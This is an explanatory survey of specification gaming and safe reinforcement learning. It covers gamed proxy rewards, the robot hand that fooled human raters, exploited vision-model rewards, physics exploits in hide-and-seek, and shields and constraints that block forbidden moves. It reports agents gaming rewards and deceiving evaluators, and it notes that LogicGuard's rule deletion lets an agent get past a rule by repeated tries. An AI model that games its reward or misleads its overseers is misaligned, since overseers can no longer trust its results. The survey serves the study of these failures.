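| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
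| Glucose | Counts medical risk, not cost | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward was a short average commute, but the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Because the highway had many more cars than the ramp, this raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped cars stuck. The smaller agents had driven acceptably with the same proxy, so someone who tested only those would have had no reason to worry.

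More capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while time went on, which let them survive without shooting. Another Riverraid proxy undervalued smooth movement. The table lists no fall for that proxy, but longer training on it lowered the true reward after an initial rise.

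Some of the falls in true reward are also open to argument. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored badly only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before people could see the danger. The larger glucose agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin they used cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Many patients would call that better treatment. The traffic results don't depend on this kind of judgement, because no driver wants to be held on a ramp indefinitely.

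Checking that the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together is not a reliable guard against this. Pan and colleagues found that in most cases they did, even where the agent ended up gaming the proxy. Only the speed-for-commute proxy was negatively correlated with the true reward. A correlation describes situations the agent has already met, but training moves the agent towards new ones where the proxy is high.

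### Recognising a policy that has gone wrong

Even when the true reward is impractical to measure all the time, an operator might notice that a policy behaves strangely. Pan and colleagues based a test called Polynomaly on this idea. The detector receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not excellent, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic.

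Their detectors let the unknown policy drive. At regular intervals they look at the situation it has reached and compare how likely each policy would be to take each action there. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, one measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\|M)$$

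KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is 0 if the policies agree completely, about 0.37 if the trusted policy would brake with a probability of 10% and the unknown one with 90%, and at most about 0.69. The detector then takes the mean or the range of the values over the whole drive. A second measure, the Hellinger distance, works in much the same way.

Pan and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, which measures how often it rated a problematic policy as stranger than an acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. The mean Jensen–Shannon detector scored 88.9% on one traffic task, but only 52.7% on the task where cars stopped on the ramp and 45.2% on COVID. A detector based on the range of Hellinger distances scored 88.1% on COVID but 57.1% on another traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and an operator facing a new kind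 of misbehaviour would not know in advance which one to trust.

Even the good figures rest on few cases. One task had ten policies, seven of them problematic, which makes 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. The best score on that task, 81%, means the detector put 17 of those pairs in the right order. One author also labelled the policies by hand and left out the ambiguous ones, which an operator would most need help with.

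A deeper problem is that these detectors measure difference, not harm. A policy that drives much better than the trusted one will also look strange, and a policy whose individual actions look normal can still lead to a terrible outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found this in the glucose simulation, where keeping an agent's doses close to a safe policy's did not stop its patients' blood sugar from going far outside the healthy range. Comparing the situations the two policies reached captured the problem better than comparing their actions.

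Newer work on anomaly detection does not necessarily address gamed rewards. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing detectors, tests them on faults that researchers inject into a recording or into the running environment. This is useful for finding a broken sensor, but the boat in the lagoon had no broken parts and did what training had taught it to do.

### Letting people judge the behaviour

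OpenAI suggested several remedies for CoastRunners. One was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all human players would try to finish the course. Another was to have people evaluate the agent's behavior, and OpenAI speculated that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed this second idea into a working method. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If $\hat r(\sigma)$ is the total reward it assigns to clip $\sigma$, then the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

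$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat r(\sigma^2)}}.$$

If one clip has 2 more points than the other, people should choose it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the model's rewards and produces new clips for people to compare.

Learning from human comparisons makes it possible to train behaviour that a person can recognise but can't easily describe in code. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward that the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the true reward.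 Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Q\*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because people found the short clips they compared confusing. Short clips could have misled people in CoastRunners too, since a boat hitting a target may look like it is racing well in a two-second clip.

An agent can also game a learned reward. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model was not trained on the situations that the agent reached later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, so it played endless identical rallies. Asking for new comparisons throughout training mostly prevents this, because people see the odd behaviour and rate it lower.

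Fresh comparisons don't help when the behaviour fools the person making them. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This solved the problem with the hand, but like a higher reward for finishing the boat race, it only addressed a trick the team had already seen.

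### Rewards that language models write and judge

Human comparisons are still expensive, and since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used language and vision models to write the rewards or do the judging.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues gave a language model a one-sentence request for an agent that wins races in Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The model wrote several reward functions as code, and a training program used each one to train an agent. A vision model then picked the best agent, a person commented on it, and the language model wrote new reward functions. The process ran for four rounds.

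Some of the agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. Ma and colleagues therefore disqualified any agent that spent more time off the course, or in contact with other cars, than the worst of five agents trained on an expert-designed reward. All ten runs with human comments produced an agent that passed, compared with only three of ten when a language model wrote the comments. The vision model agreed with human experts about which of two agents was better 74% of the time, close to the 79% at which the experts agreed with each other, so choosing between agents was not obviously the weak point. The human comments seem to have kept the rewards consistent with the rules. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may need less help.

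A stranger case occurred in *NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on a reward derived from a language model's judgments of what counts as progress, then tested whether it could reach a character called the Oracle. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells it, the agent took a drug that made its character hallucinate, so that an Oracle appeared next to it. The game's own check, which was ordinary code and involved no language model, detected the Oracle's symbol beside the character and counted the task as done. The language model's reward had made the agent good enough at the game to find this flaw in the check, which fits what Pan and colleagues saw when they enlarged their networks.

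Most of the 2026 results concern vision models that score how well a simulated or real robot is doing. These models sometimes make basic mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, giving 5 out of 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, and 2 out of 5 to one that did open the drawer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that such models can give the same recording contradictory scores when someone rewords the instruction.

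Training then favours behaviour that exploits these mistakes. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro quickly found behaviour that the model wrongly rated as successful. The researchers trained their own reward model on videos of robots making and undoing progress, and it reasons in words about what has changed from one frame to the next. With this model as the only source of reward, robots that started from random movement learned 24 of 40 tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for rival reward models.

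Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a kind of gaming that an operator could easily miss. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers and trained it on the scores of a vision model called Robometer. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts, and in another 14% it opened the upper drawer further instead. Training raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by about 11. When they instead used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, the success rate rose by 14 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly rose. The trained policies behaved similarly on a real arm, where training on Robometer raised the wrong-drawer rate from 8% to 24%.

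An operator who watched only the success rate would have seen it rise and been satisfied, whereas anybody could see that the boat in CoastRunners never finished. Robometer would also have passed a test of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.85 for telling successes from failures, because most failures were clumsy attempts that achieved little and were easy to mark down. Its AUROC for telling successes from wrong-drawer attempts was only 0.54, close to guessing.

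Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that raises the score $r$ while penalising the policy for straying from its starting behaviour $\pi_0$. The ideal outcome of such training gives each possible run $\tau$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a large $\beta$ means a strong penalty. High-scoring runs become more common and low-scoring ones rarer. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly if its average score is higher than the average of the runs it can replace. On the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong drawers 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. So both successes and wrong drawers increased, at the expense of the clumsy attempts.

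An operator can therefore check a reward before training on it. The operator runs the untrained policy a few hundred times, sorts the runs by outcome, scores them with the reward, and sees whether any unwanted outcome scores above the runs it competes with. The check gave the right answer in all nine of the researchers' experiments, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In one experiment, a robot had to stack a bright red cube and not a similar one beside it. The researchers predicted trouble for only one of three arrangements of the cubes, and wrong stacks rose only in that arrangement, from 20% to 69%. However, the operator has to think of the unwanted outcome first to sort the runs by it.

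They also found a fix for simulated training. After each run, the program puts every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it started, redraws the camera images and has Robometer score them. The upper drawer, which started partly open, then looks no further open, so pulling it earns little reward. With this reward, the arm improved as much as it did with the simulator's own record, and it opened wrong drawers only slightly more often. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever another drawer moved. That failed because the arm often nudged the other drawers while opening the right one.

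## Blocking forbidden moves in Atari games and in formal models

The boat in *CoastRunners* crashed and caught fire repeatedly, which was harmless because it was only a game. When crashes would do real harm, a better reward is not enough, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try a bad move before it can learn that the move is bad. An operator who wants to prevent certain moves entirely, even early in training, can put a check between the agent and its avatar.

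### A person with a veto

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person supervise an agent learning to play three Atari games. They slowed each game so the person could watch every frame. Whenever the agent chose a disastrous move, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed.

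Atari games contain no real disasters, so the researchers chose certain events to count as disasters. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not die on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game. With blocking, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, blocking only reduced the death rate, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

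Other agents received the penalties, but their moves weren't blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, these agents kept causing disasters even though the penalty was larger than anything they could earn in a game. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Once an agent has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it rarely sees what happens there, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a disastrous move varied between one in a billion and 30%, so the Blocker has to stay on permanently.

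The human labour is the main obstacle. The time a person must spend watching is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted disaster, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted disasters that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The agent was clumsy at first and supplied examples quickly. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a disaster only about once in 100,000 observations. If the agent had been that careful from the start, someone would have had to watch for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the avatar can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimated at least a year.

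Even a clumsy agent can stop supplying examples of forbidden moves too early. In Space Invaders, when the person blocked shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it. The researchers estimated that someone would have to watch for 70 hours to see the agent shoot at the other barriers too, so they started some games with it in the middle or on the right.

Automating more of the person's job is still a research problem. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on real robots, reports that most systems of this kind rely on a person to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. In the paper's own system, a second learning agent does these jobs, and the person remains as a backup.

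Saunders and colleagues used only disasters that a last-moment correction can prevent. A Pong paddle can turn back just before it enters the zone, but a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

### Shields that plan ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the cliff to explain shielding. A shield is a program that blocks any action that would leave the agent unable to keep a given rule. To build one, the operator needs the rule and a model of the world.

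The rule is a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. The symbol $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step", so $G\,\neg\text{pit}$ means that the avatar is never in the pit. Rules can also cover several steps. In one of the researchers' test worlds, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, which can be written as

$$G\,\neg(\text{bomb} \wedge X\,\text{bomb} \wedge XX\,\text{bomb}).$$

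The model, which researchers call an abstraction, lists what might happen after each action. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include every outcome that could lead to a violation. A program then treats the model as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst outcome. It computes the winning region, the set of situations from which the agent can follow the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to keep the agent inside that region.

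An invented grid shows how this works:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | start | floor | ice | ice | pit |
| **B** | floor | floor | floor | floor | goal |

The agent can move its avatar one square up, down, left or right. On ice, the avatar may instead slide one square to the right, whatever the agent chose. The rule is $G\,\neg\text{pit}$.

The program works backwards from the pit. Square A4 is lost, because the avatar may slide from there into the pit whatever the agent does. A3 is lost too, because the avatar may slide from there to A4. A2 is not lost, because the agent can still go left or down. No square in row B is lost either. The winning region is therefore A1, A2 and row B. When the avatar is on A2, the shield blocks the move to the right.

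That move is risky because the avatar could then slide to A4, where no move would be certain to keep it out of the pit. The avatar might well walk off the ice safely from A3, which is not a forbidden square and is two squares from the pit. A simpler check that blocked only moves straight into the pit would therefore allow the move. The shield still lets the agent reach the goal along row B.

In one of the researchers' examples, the agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Once open, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two litres flow in per second. The tank must not overflow, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though there is still room.

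A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields in grid worlds, a driving simulation and the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. In the driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In Seaquest, the shielded agent scored about as well as the unshielded one and never broke the rules.

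These guarantees hold only if the model is right. If B3 also contained a pit that the model left out, the shield would let the avatar walk into it. If something happens that is impossible in the model, the method counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield permits every action from then on.

### A limit on the average

In constrained reinforcement learning, the restriction is part of the training objective. Alongside the reward, the operator writes a cost $C$ for harmful events and sets a limit $d$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe the standard form, in which the agent maximises its return subject to

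$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \le d.$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all runs that the policy $\pi$ might produce. Here the operator only has to decide how much harm is acceptable, whereas a penalty requires guessing how much reward a given harm is worth.

Suppose the grid above has a coin on A3, and the avatar slides on one icy step in ten. If the agent fetches the coin and then moves down, the avatar will fall into the pit only if it slides twice in a row, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If a fall has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, then $J_C(\pi) = 0.01$. With a limit of 0.02, this policy is acceptable, even though the avatar will fall into the pit about 100 times in 10,000 runs. The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A policy that caused one disaster in every 10,000 runs, with a cost of 100,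 would have the same $J_C$.

The shield would block the move to the coin no matter how rare the slides were, because its model records only that they can happen. The agent would miss a coin it could have fetched safely 99 times out of 100.

Setting the limit to zero would in principle rule out every fall, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. But a training program estimates the average from a limited number of runs, which may not include a rare fall. The method of Achiam and colleagues also guarantees only that the policy nearly satisfies the limit after each update.

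Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that the total cost of a single run exceeds some amount $\ell$. They use an inequality that holds for any distribution of costs with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(\text{cost} \ge \mu + \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

To keep this probability below 2%, the standard deviation must be no more than a seventh of the gap $\lambda$ between the average cost and the limit. A policy with a low average but occasional very bad runs fails this test.

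One of their test worlds is a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares, where each visit to an icy square adds 1 to a total that is limited to 5.5 per run. An ordinary agent exceeded the limit in 31% of runs, while their agent exceeded it in 1.6%. Their agent earned a lower average reward, 0.67 compared with 1.0. A limit on each run is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average, but the operator still accepts violations in up to one run in fifty.

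*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the strictest version, which requires the cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent under such a limit must track the damage it has already done. A move that is acceptable at the start of a run may be unacceptable once the agent has reached the limit.

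### Knowing in advance what to forbid

Someone has to write both the cost function and the temporal rule before training begins. Human vetoes are easier for the operator, who only has to recognise a disaster that is about to happen. This should help with harms that are easy to see but hard to define. Saunders and colleagues hardly tested this, because they chose the disasters beforehand and two of them did the watching. A person also can't veto a harm they don't notice. Because a cost function counts only the harms that somebody listed, other researchers have tried penalising side effects in general.

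Shields require the most knowledge because the operator must also know how the world can behave. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the situation.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a shield enforces the right rule using a wrong model. They trained agents on Seaquest with a shield whose model assumed the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, oxygen ran out twice as fast once it had fallen to a certain level. Their own shield checks its assumptions during the game. When one fails, a program rewrites the model to fit what happened and computes a new shield. They also tested two constrained agents, one trained with Achiam and colleagues'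 method.

| Agent | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 19% | 0% | 0 |
| Fixed shield | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Fixed shield with the correct model | 100% | 100% | 76 |
| Self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | 59 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (constrained) | 100% | 100% | 22 |

The fixed shield failed completely because it sent the submarine up too late. The constrained agents survived because they had learned to be extremely cautious. In training, too, they had earned only about 20 points, while the agents with shields had earned more than 200.

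Caution did not help in the second test world, a mine with a water pump. The pump had to run when the water was high and stay off when there was methane, which could explode. The model ruled out high water and methane occurring together. When they did, the two rules contradicted each other, and the constrained agents succeeded in only about 1% of test runs. The self-repairing shield succeeded every time, because the program changed the first rule so that the pump had to run only when the water was high and there was no methane. Dropping the methane rule whenever the water was high would also have removed the contradiction. The choice between these repairs depends on whether a flood is worse than an explosion, which nobody had written into the rules, so a person should check such a repair.

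### Shields for learned models and language-model agents

Shields remain rare outside research on shielding. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this partly to the expertise needed to build a model, and offers software that adds shields to a widely used interface for training worlds. Other researchers have the program learn the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for the probability of each outcome and builds a shield that is safe even under the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee holds with high confidence, but not certainty.

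In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a backup policy only to avoid breaking a rule, which a person must write. Before each move, the shield estimates the risk of a violation if the agent makes that move and the backup policy then takes over. If the risk is too high, the backup policy acts instead. An operator who accepts a 1% risk over a run of 100 steps can allow 0.01% per step. This limit is guaranteed from the start of training if the operator supplies an exact model, but if the program has to learn the risks, its early estimates may be wrong.

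Researchers have also begun to use temporal logic with language-model agents in simulated households. *SENTINEL* (2025) checks samples of an agent's behaviour against temporal-logic rules. This can reveal violations but can't guarantee that there are no others. *RoboSafe* (2025) checks agents while they act, using a safeguard that includes a vision-language model.

In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a second language model writes the rules, whereas people wrote the action gates in the virtual town Emergence World. The model reads a record of the agent's actions and proposes rules to prevent the agent's mistakes, such as "if the agent has a wooden pickaxe, it must not craft another". Software checks each new action against the rules. If an action breaks a rule, the agent is told which one and chooses again.

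In Minecraft, where the agent had to mine a diamond, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the checks blocked another 15%. On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. These results are stronger evidence of competence than of safety, because many of the rules stopped the agent from wasting effort or trying things the game doesn't allow. Gokhale and colleagues say experts should write the safety rules, but their experiments used only rules from the second model.

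The software also deletes a rule if it blocks the agent too often, in case the rule is blocking the only way forward. This is sensible for a rule about pickaxes, but it lets an agent get past a rule by trying the forbidden action enough times.

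## Hide-and-seek agents that exploited the physics of their world

A shield works only if its designer knows what can happen in the world. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) wanted to see whether agents would learn to use objects as tools from competition alone. They built a small world for games of hide-and-seek, and the agents did things in it that the researchers hadn't known were possible.

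### The arena and the reward

The game takes place in the physics simulator MuJoCo. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls and rooms. The arena also contains three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. An agent can push itself around, grab a nearby object, and lock an object in place. Grabbing an object ties it to the agent until the agent lets go, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

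A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything. After that, the hiders get +1 for each step on which all of them are out of sight and −1 for each step on which a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite, so each side scores between −144 and +144. Agents also get −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

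One neural network controlled all the agents, and part of its input told it which team each agent was on. It trained by playing against itself, and six strategies appeared in turn:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
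| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride to the fort on top of a box ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from the paper. All the figures are approximate. For example, the fourth stage took 132 million games when Baker and colleagues measured training speed. They also published their code.

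### How competition produced new strategies

Each side's success changed the problem that the other side faced. Some invented scores for the hiders show how this works:

| Hiders' strategy | Seekers chase | Seekers use ramps | Seekers surf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a fort | +140 | −60 | −60 |
| Lock the ramps, then build | +120 | +120 | −40 |
| Lock the ramps and boxes, then build | +90 | +90 | +90 |

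While the seekers only chase, the hiders do best to build their fort immediately, because locking things takes time. Once the seekers start using ramps, the hiders do best to lock the ramps first. While the ramps are unlocked, the seekers gain nothing from surfing, since a ramp gets them into the fort just as well. After the ramps are locked, surfing raises the seekers' score from −120 to +40, and the hiders then do best to lock everything. The boat in *CoastRunners* had no such reason to change its behavior, because its lagoon stayed the same however often it circled.

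A long period of training without new strategies is therefore weak evidence that an agent has finished learning. Baker and colleagues thought that locking the ramps would be the last strategy, but box surfing appeared about 270 million games later. Someone inspecting the agents halfway through that period would probably have seen four sensible strategies and no sign of box surfing.

### How an agent surfs on a box

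The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, and the hiders have locked the ramps at the edge of the arena. Agents can still climb a locked ramp, so the seeker drags an unlocked box next to one, walks up the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves towards the fort, and the box moves with it.

This would be impossible for a person on a crate. To move forwards, the person has to push backwards on the crate with a force $F$. If the person is also holding on to the crate, the two forces cancel out, and the pair stays where it is. In the simulator, the force that moves an agent acts on its body from outside, even when the agent isn't touching the ground. Nothing pushes back on the box, so the agent and the box accelerate together at

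$$a = \frac{F - f}{m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}}},$$

where $f$ is the friction between the box and the floor.

Surfing requires both the outside force and the grab. Without the grab, the agent would walk off the edge of the box. A designer who tested moving and grabbing separately could easily have missed the problem. One fix would be to let the force act only when the agent is standing on something it isn't holding.

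Baker and colleagues left the flaw in, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking the boxes while the seekers could not move. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Small teams often ran out of time, which is probably why the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned this defence.

### The exploits that the researchers blocked

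In early versions, the arena had no boundary. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run away with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers put walls around the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. When they later removed the outer walls as an experiment, with one hider and one seeker, the hiders again ran away behind boxes.

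The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to make it pass through the simulated wall, out of the seekers' reach. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues penalised agents both for leaving and for taking objects outside.

### Which of these actions were unintended?

Pushing a ramp through a wall serves the same purpose as locking it at the edge, and the hiders earn +1 per step for staying hidden either way. The only difference is that the first method moves the ramp through a wall that should be solid, and the reward included no penalty for that.

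The researchers' surprise is not a reliable guide either. They had predicted that the agents would run, chase and build forts, and Quanta Magazine reports that none of the first four stages surprised them. Box surfing did surprise them, but Baker told the magazine that it was exciting when it happened. OpenAI presented the six strategies as a success, including some that it "did not know our environment supported". Yet the paper lists surfing among the "unwanted behaviors" that future worlds should prevent.

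These reactions are compatible because the project had two aims. Surfing was good evidence that competition keeps producing new strategies, but it was a poor result for anyone who hoped the skills would carry over to real objects, because no robot could move a crate this way. Whether surfing was out of scope therefore depends on which aim is considered, whereas running away forever was useless for both.

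In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, then trapped them there with boxes. The rules allowed this, and it did not exploit any flaw in the physics. A designer who had frozen the seekers to give the hiders a fair head start might still have called it cheating, but Baker and colleagues reported it as a further sign of what competition can produce.

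In the same variant, the researchers tried to keep the hiders near the food by taking away a point whenever a hider came too close to the outer wall after the head start. When they applied this penalty throughout the game, the hiders adapted by staying in the middle and using a long box to push the seekers into the corner. The penalty only doubled the training they needed to learn the trick.

### Tests that missed a skill

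The score is a poor measure of what such agents have learned, because it can stay level while both teams improve. Measuring how far objects moved was not much better, since box surfing only slightly increased the movement of boxes. Baker and colleagues therefore gave the agents five tests, most of which included some further training on the new task. They compared the results with those of agents that had no earlier training and agents that had previously trained only to explore.

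The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tests. In two of these they had to lock boxes while remembering a place or an order, and in the third they had to put boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the explorers at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. The last test was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had built forts in millions of games, but they learned this task more slowly than agents that started from scratch and did no better in the end.

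OpenAI concluded that the agents had the skill but could not use it in another setting without more training. The researchers suspected that the network stored its skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse, but they did not test this. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tests as agents from later stages. An operator who relied on the shelter test would therefore not have known that these agents could build forts. The tests could not have revealed box surfing either, because people don't write tests for skills they believe to be impossible.

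### Evolved creatures and other exploits

Simulated creatures were already exploiting faulty physics in the 1990s. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims used evolution, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues later did for Q\*bert, but he evolved the bodies of his block creatures along with their policies. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), his creatures also competed with each other, as the hide-and-seek agents later did.

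*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes some of Sims's early attempts to evolve walking creatures. He scored them on their average speed over ten seconds, and they grew tall and stiff, and fell over. When a 20-metre tower topples without slipping, its centre moves about 10 metres sideways, so over ten seconds it averages 1 metre per second without taking a step. The physics was correct in this case, but the score rewarded falling. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

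But the creatures that swam did exploit the physics. Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method, which moves everything forward in small time steps $\Delta t$ and assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. The error is easiest to see with a weight that swings on a spring without friction. Its energy should stay the same, but at each step the Euler method multiplies it by

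$$1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2,$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains about half its energy again in one second. At five swings per second, its energy grows about 12,000-fold. Fast movements gain far more free energy than slow ones, and Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Others, bred for jumping, knocked two corners of their own bodies together and set off an error that threw them into the air.

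A similar problem affected *NERO*, a 2005 video game in which robot characters evolve during play. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game's engine and let them walk up the walls. The developers had to fix this before release.

Like Krakovna's list, the 32 stories that Lehman and colleagues chose don't show how common such exploits are. But they come from the people who did the experiments, and anyone can watch some of Sims's failures in a "bloopers" video on his website. Lehman and colleagues advise regularly looking at what the simulated bodies are doing, because a high score can come from a bug.

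*AI Finds A Way* describes a similar problem with agents trained to fight small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their soldiers and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

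Another check is to run the agent in a different version of the world. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game *Doom*. The agent found a way to move that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, but a trick like this fails in the actual game. The hide-and-seek arena wasn't an imitation of another game, but its agents could have been tested in a second physics simulator instead.

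### Agents that look for exploits on purpose

Game studios now train agents to find exploits before players do. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game *NHL 26*. The agent controlled one attacker and earned a reward for each goal, with smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the goal and taking promising shots. The researchers limited how often the agent could act and smoothed its movements so that a human player could copy whatever it found.

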